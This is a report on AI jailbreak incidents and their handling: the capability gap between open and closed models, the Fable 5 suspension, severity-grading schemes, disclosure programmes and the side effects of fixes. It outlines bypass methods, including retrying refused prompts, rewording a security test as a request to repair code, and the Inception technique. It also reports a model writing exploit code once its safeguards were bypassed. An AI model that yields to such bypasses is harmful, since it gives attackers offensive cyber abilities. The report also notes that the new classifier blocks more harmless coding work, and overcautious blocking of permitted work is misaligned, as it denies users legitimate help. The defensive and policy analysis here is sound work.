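The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was 5 months behind on the short tasks but did worse on the simulated networks, scoring below a model released 7 months earlier. Safeguards barely slowed the testers, who got past DeepSeek's occasional refusals by trying again. The open models were also cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

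These figures allow a rough estimate of how long a jailbroken closed model offers something that a free one doesn't. Suppose a new closed model is 4 to 7 months ahead of the open ones. In Anthropic's study, the average jailbreak reduced Opus 4.6 roughly to the normal level of Opus 4.5, which is three months older. The remaining head start would then be

4 − 3 = 1 month to 7 − 3 = 4 months

If a jailbreak barely weakens the model, the attacker would keep the full 4-to-7-month lead over free, downloadable models. After that, jailbreaking the same model would add little ability, and downloading a free one would save the attacker the effort and the risk of losing an account.

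The estimate combines biology questions with hacking tasks, and nobody has measured how much these jailbreaks reduce performance on the institute's cyber tests. If they reduce performance on long attacks as much as they did on the long biology tasks, the head start could disappear. But the leading closed models made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI warns that its figures don't predict how soon open models will match them. A later joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation points to a wider gap. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading US models at developing exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser. A jailbreak of one of those US models could therefore give an attacker considerably more than a few months' head start. These results don't apply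 to biology, since AISI tested only cyber abilities.

Attackers' choice of models is another clue to how much the models help them. One criminal group stole production API keys from an AI company and attacked about thirty others in four days, in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. A developer of electronic-warfare software in China ran a model on his own network but still used Claude as well. People who go to this trouble presumably think closed models are better, although some may care more about convenience or stolen computing time than ability.

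Testers can estimate how much a jailbreak of a particular product helps an attacker by using harmless questions with known answers in the subject they are worried about, including some long tasks. They put the questions to the model normally, then through each jailbreak that got past the safeguards, and finally to the best model that anyone can download. They should use the score from the jailbreak that preserves the most ability, not the average. If the three scores are 85%, 78% and 76%, the jailbreak adds about 2 points to what an attacker already has, and the developer might reasonably fix it in the next routine update. If the downloadable model scores 50%, the same jailbreak adds 28 points and needs an urgent response. Testers should repeat the comparison whenever a stronger open model appears.

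## Responding to a reported jailbreak

Testing before release won't find every jailbreak, so a developer needs a plan for handling reports of new ones. The developer has to reproduce the report, grade it, contain the danger, fix the weakness, tell others who may be at risk and check what the fix has broken. A business that uses the model needs a shorter plan, because its supplier may withdraw the model without notice, as happened to users of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

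### Fable 5's suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On the same day it gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

After learning of their report, the US government applied export controls to both models on 12 June, barring foreign nationals from using them inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day.

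The directive gave no details of the national-security concern behind it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes it as a fear that people could jailbreak a leading model to gain offensive cyber abilities. That fear had some basis, since Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and a bypass that worked broadly on Fable 5 would have given those abilities to anyone with an account. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that before launch the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken Fable 5 within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer automated tasks. The administration said its information came from a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, the directive came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable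 access. Anthropic's account does not mention an earlier demand to do so.

Anthropic argues that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. The Kimi K2.7 result supports Anthropic's argument most strongly, because anyone can download that model.

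The comparison is hard to check because Anthropic summarised Amazon's report without publishing it. Anthropic also did not state how many flaws the report covered or how many attempts each model needed. Even if weaker models found these flaws, the same technique could have led Fable 5 to harder ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but that is the company's own judgement. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic had added a new safeguard, so officials may still have thought the original bypass serious.

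### Reproducing the report

A jailbreak report should include the exact prompts, the complete answers, the product and settings, the date, and the number of failed attempts. Early in the dispute, Anthropic said it had seen only "verbal evidence" of the bypass, which gives testers very little to repeat.

A few failed attempts don't show that a report is wrong. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time, testers who try it 20 times have a 36% chance of seeing no success (0.95^20). They need about 60 tries to bring that below 5%. They should start with the same product the reporter used, then switch the safeguards off one at a time to find which one failed. They should also try variants of the prompt and run it on other models, because the results will affect the grade and show which other developers to warn. CNAS proposes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National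 Security Agency do this testing for serious incidents, so that officials have their own results before they decide how to respond.

Public jailbreak claims often lack enough evidence to test. Soon after Fable 5 launched, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator said he had bypassed its safeguards using several AI agents, and he posted what he described as its internal system prompt. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic said the examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. Leaking a system prompt would not have counted as a jailbreak anyway, because Anthropic publishes such prompts itself and treats their disclosure as outside the scope of its cyber jailbreak work.

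In July 2026, there was a claim that someone had a universal jailbreak and was withholding it. No first-hand source confirms this. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that month, but this doesn't refute the claim, because FAR.AI searched known techniques and could have missed a private one. A developer can't fix a jailbreak it hasn't seen, but it can ask the claimant to demonstrate the method on harmless test questions or show it to a third party both sides trust.

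### Grading it

When the controls ended, Anthropic said it was drafting a common way to grade jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It soon published a draft, the Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The grade depends on four criteria:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have;
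- breadth, or how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on;
- ease of weaponisation, or how much effort and skill in prompting it takes to turn the technique into an attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different skills. A jailbreak might speed up an expert hacker's work, which is a large gain, but still take weeks of skilled prompting. The gain is smaller if many of the model's answers are wrong, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones.

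The scores add up to a provisional level, which graders may raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow technique has revealed a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if combining the jailbreak with another unfixed one makes it more dangerous. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0.

Because jailbreaks are graded against existing tools, a jailbreak's grade can fall even if the jailbreak stays the same. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, the Log4j flaw that ChatGPT declined to exploit in the 2023 study. In that example, a jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

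In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a similar scheme, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* found the two schemes strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's. The Forum was taking comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework before then.

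The Forum scores four criteria from 0 to 3. The last column below gives estimated scores for the Amazon bypass, based on the public descriptions. Neither Anthropic nor the Forum has endorsed these estimates.

| Criterion | Score of 0 | Score of 3 | Amazon's bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards | 0, if Anthropic's comparison holds |
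| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign | 1: several flaws and one exploit demonstration |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person must steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort | 2: easy to prompt, but the output was not a finished attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | 3: the press described the basic idea |

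Adding the four numbers gives 6 out of 12, which looks moderately serious. The Forum avoids this result by making capability gain both a floor and a ceiling for the rating, so a jailbreak that offers nothing new can't be rated highly just because it is easy to find. The developer still handles a jailbreak rated zero through its ordinary policies. If the technique had released everything Mythos 5 can do, the capability gain score would have been 3 and the sum 9. The government and Anthropic therefore disagreed mainly about the capability gain score, which depended on evidence the public could not see.

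Anthropic called the behaviour in Amazon's report routine defensive work, but its later list of forbidden uses only partly supports that description. The list puts finding flaws that other models can also find in a low-risk category, and exploit development in a high-risk category that Fable 5 should block. The exploit demonstration was therefore probably a failure of the safeguards, even if it gave an attacker almost no help.

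A jailbreak's grade also depends on which existing tools graders compare it with. If they include every competitor's poorly guarded model, one company's weak safeguards lower the grades of jailbreaks at every other company. Assessors should state which models they included and whether attackers can actually access them.

Other schemes ask different questions. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, uses the formula

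score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.30 × R + 0.30 × F)

V is the share of vendors the jailbreak works on, M the share of models, R the share of test subjects to which an attacker can adapt it, and F the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on three of five vendors and seven of ten models, can be adapted to two of three subjects and gives answers of 80% quality, for a score of 6.95. The formula helps determine how many companies to warn, but it doesn't account for what the attacker could already do, so the score isn't enough to decide whether to withdraw a model.

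CNAS would also grade depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for one exchange, a long conversation or an extended automated task. Depth is worth adding to either of the newer schemes, because jailbreaks can reduce a model's performance much more on long tasks.

### Containing the danger

While engineers work on a permanent fix, the developer can block the known prompts, suspend accounts that use them, require proof of identity for some functions, or withdraw the model. The choice should depend on the jailbreak's severity grade. Anthropic says it will start preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

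Withdrawing a model stops the jailbreak but also stops all legitimate use. Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks because of a technique that, according to Anthropic, gave attackers no more than a downloadable model would have. Fable 5 already passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could in principle have sent all security-related requests there for a while, which might have been enough to deal with the jailbreak. However, the directive concerned users' nationality, so a change to the safeguards would not have satisfied it. A developer that verifies its customers in advance has more options when it receives such an order.

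A business should assume that any hosted model could become unavailable overnight. It should keep a second model ready, preferably from another developer, and test it in advance with the business's own instructions and filters, because the replacement may have weaker safeguards. Staff also need to know who has authority to switch and which tasks can wait. The fallback plan should also cover losing access through a particular service, even if the model is still available elsewhere. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services did not get it back that day, though Anthropic promised to restore those routes as quickly as possible.

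The business may also receive a report about its own product. If a visitor shows the shop from the threat model how to make its chatbot give advice on fraud, the shop can switch the chatbot that same day to fixed answers about orders and deliveries. It should send the visitor's prompts privately to the model's developer and keep them off its public support pages.

### Fixing the weakness

Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

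The 99% figure applies to one technique. Anthropic didn't report the number of trials or any figure for variants. The classifier could block Amazon's method almost every time and still miss a different request for the same help. A buyer should ask for results on the original prompts, on variants written by people who know how the fix works, and on the same approach in another subject. Results on the original prompts show only that the developer has dealt with the examples in the report.

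Fixes can also stop working when the developer updates a model, so the developer should keep every reported prompt in a private test set and run it against each new version. A complaint from December 2026 shows why retesting matters. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news article that relays a researcher's account, says he and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. He says he reported them and Anthropic marked them "resolved". He says he tried one of them again, a technique called Inception, shortly before the company's stock-market listing, and the same prompts still worked. He also says Anthropic did not answer his reports.

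CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a public warning from the institute's centre for coordinating reports of software flaws, independently supports part of the background. It describes Inception as a jailbreak that affected several companies' services in April 2025. This confirms that the technique existed, but not that Claude was still vulnerable in December 2026 or that Anthropic ignored anyone. The article does not include a reply from Anthropic.

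A complaint that a "resolved" jailbreak still works would be easier to judge if "resolved" had a fixed meaning. When closing a report, a developer could state which model version it tested, how many times it tried the jailbreak and how many of those attempts still succeeded. The researcher would then know whether a later success was a new failure or one of the few the developer had accepted.

### Telling other people

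A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, and an attacker refused by one model can try another. The developer that first learns of a jailbreak should therefore warn the others, and tell the government if the potential harm is serious. Anthropic has promised to notify US officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to let them test the new safeguards independently. Customers need to know which product versions were affected and when, so that they can check their records. Telling the public can usually wait until there is a fix.

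Outsiders find many of these jailbreaks, and few companies make them easy to report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, compare what companies offer for reporting them. Both have a stake in the subject, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself.

| Developer and programme | Terms for jailbreak reports in August 2026 |
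|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, weapons (biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear) | Paid; researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA); no outside disclosure without consent |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Unpaid; open to anyone without an NDA; researchers may publish after agreeing the timing, and may tell other affected developers |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | Jailbreaks fall outside their vulnerability disclosure programmes |

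Anthropic opened the cyber programme on the reporting platform HackerOne after the Fable 5 suspension. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic gave it better terms because of outside pressure, since a weapons jailbreak could be just as dangerous and still falls under the stricter rules. The cyber programme pays nothing, though, and they cite Anthropic's earlier warning that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no well-paid legitimate channels.

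The NDAs have a reasonable purpose. Anyone can copy a working jailbreak, so publishing it before the fix lets attackers use it. The objection is to how long the NDAs last and how much they cover. Anthropic's weapons programme forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without consent, and it isn't clear that they may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a fixed waiting period. They would also let researchers report to governments and other affected developers at any time.

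Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. It directs people to the feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They tried the buttons, found nowhere to describe a method, and got no acknowledgement of their report. By his own account, Barton-Cooper also e-mailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply.

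Researchers also face legal risks. Trying to obtain harmful answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use. Many companies promise not to take legal action against people who report security flaws in good faith, but this promise, known as a safe harbour, may exclude jailbreaks. A careful researcher should get written permission first, use harmless stand-in questions where possible, and stop once the weakness is clear.

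Developers may also have a legal reason to leave a report unanswered. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. Nobody has shown that this explains why any particular report went unanswered. A law could remove the incentive by protecting companies that record reports and act on them.

Grading also causes conflict, because the company that receives a report usually decides how serious it is and may keep its criteria private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published criteria and an appeal to an independent expert. In the long run, they want an outside clearing house to receive reports, grade them, tell every affected developer at once and publish how long the fixes took. CERT/CC has done much of this for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, an early tool that sends reports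 about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, though it works only if developers choose to respond.

A clearing house would also need agreed definitions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic and its partners are looking for a standard definition of "universal jailbreak". A jailbreak that got answers to seven of the eight questions in Anthropic's 2025 challenge would not have counted as universal there, but it would under FAR.AI's three-quarters rule.

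### Watching for side effects

Anthropic acknowledged when it announced the fix that the new Fable 5 classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Users had already complained that the model was too restrictive at its first release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic has promised to refine the classifier but gave no figure for the extra false positives.

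Blocking this jailbreak may disrupt legitimate work more than usual, because the jailbreak closely resembled normal work. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that Amazon's researchers got their result by rewording a security-testing exercise as a request to repair code. During the suspension, Willison (2026) posted an argument on his weblog that defenders need such requests most, since they have to find a bug, fix it and test the fix. On this view, removing the ability would make the model worse at repairing software. A classifier can still partly separate legitimate from harmful requests, for example by allowing a fix and blocking a working exploit, but the test that proves a fix works may look very much like an exploit.

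A developer should measure how a fix affects legitimate use by running the same harmless requests before and after it. Suppose a software company replays 2,000 of its own coding requests, and the safeguards block 20 before the fix and 60 afterwards. A team that sends 2,000 requests a day would lose 40 more answers daily, or get them from a weaker model. The company should also check whose requests are blocked, because the people who review code for security flaws will probably lose the most answers.

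Such a fix should also have a review date. A classifier trained in two weeks under government pressure is likely to be too broad, and the developer will learn from real traffic where to narrow it. The developer should rerun the original jailbreak after each change. If widely available models can by then do everything the jailbreak unlocked, the developer may be able to lift the block.
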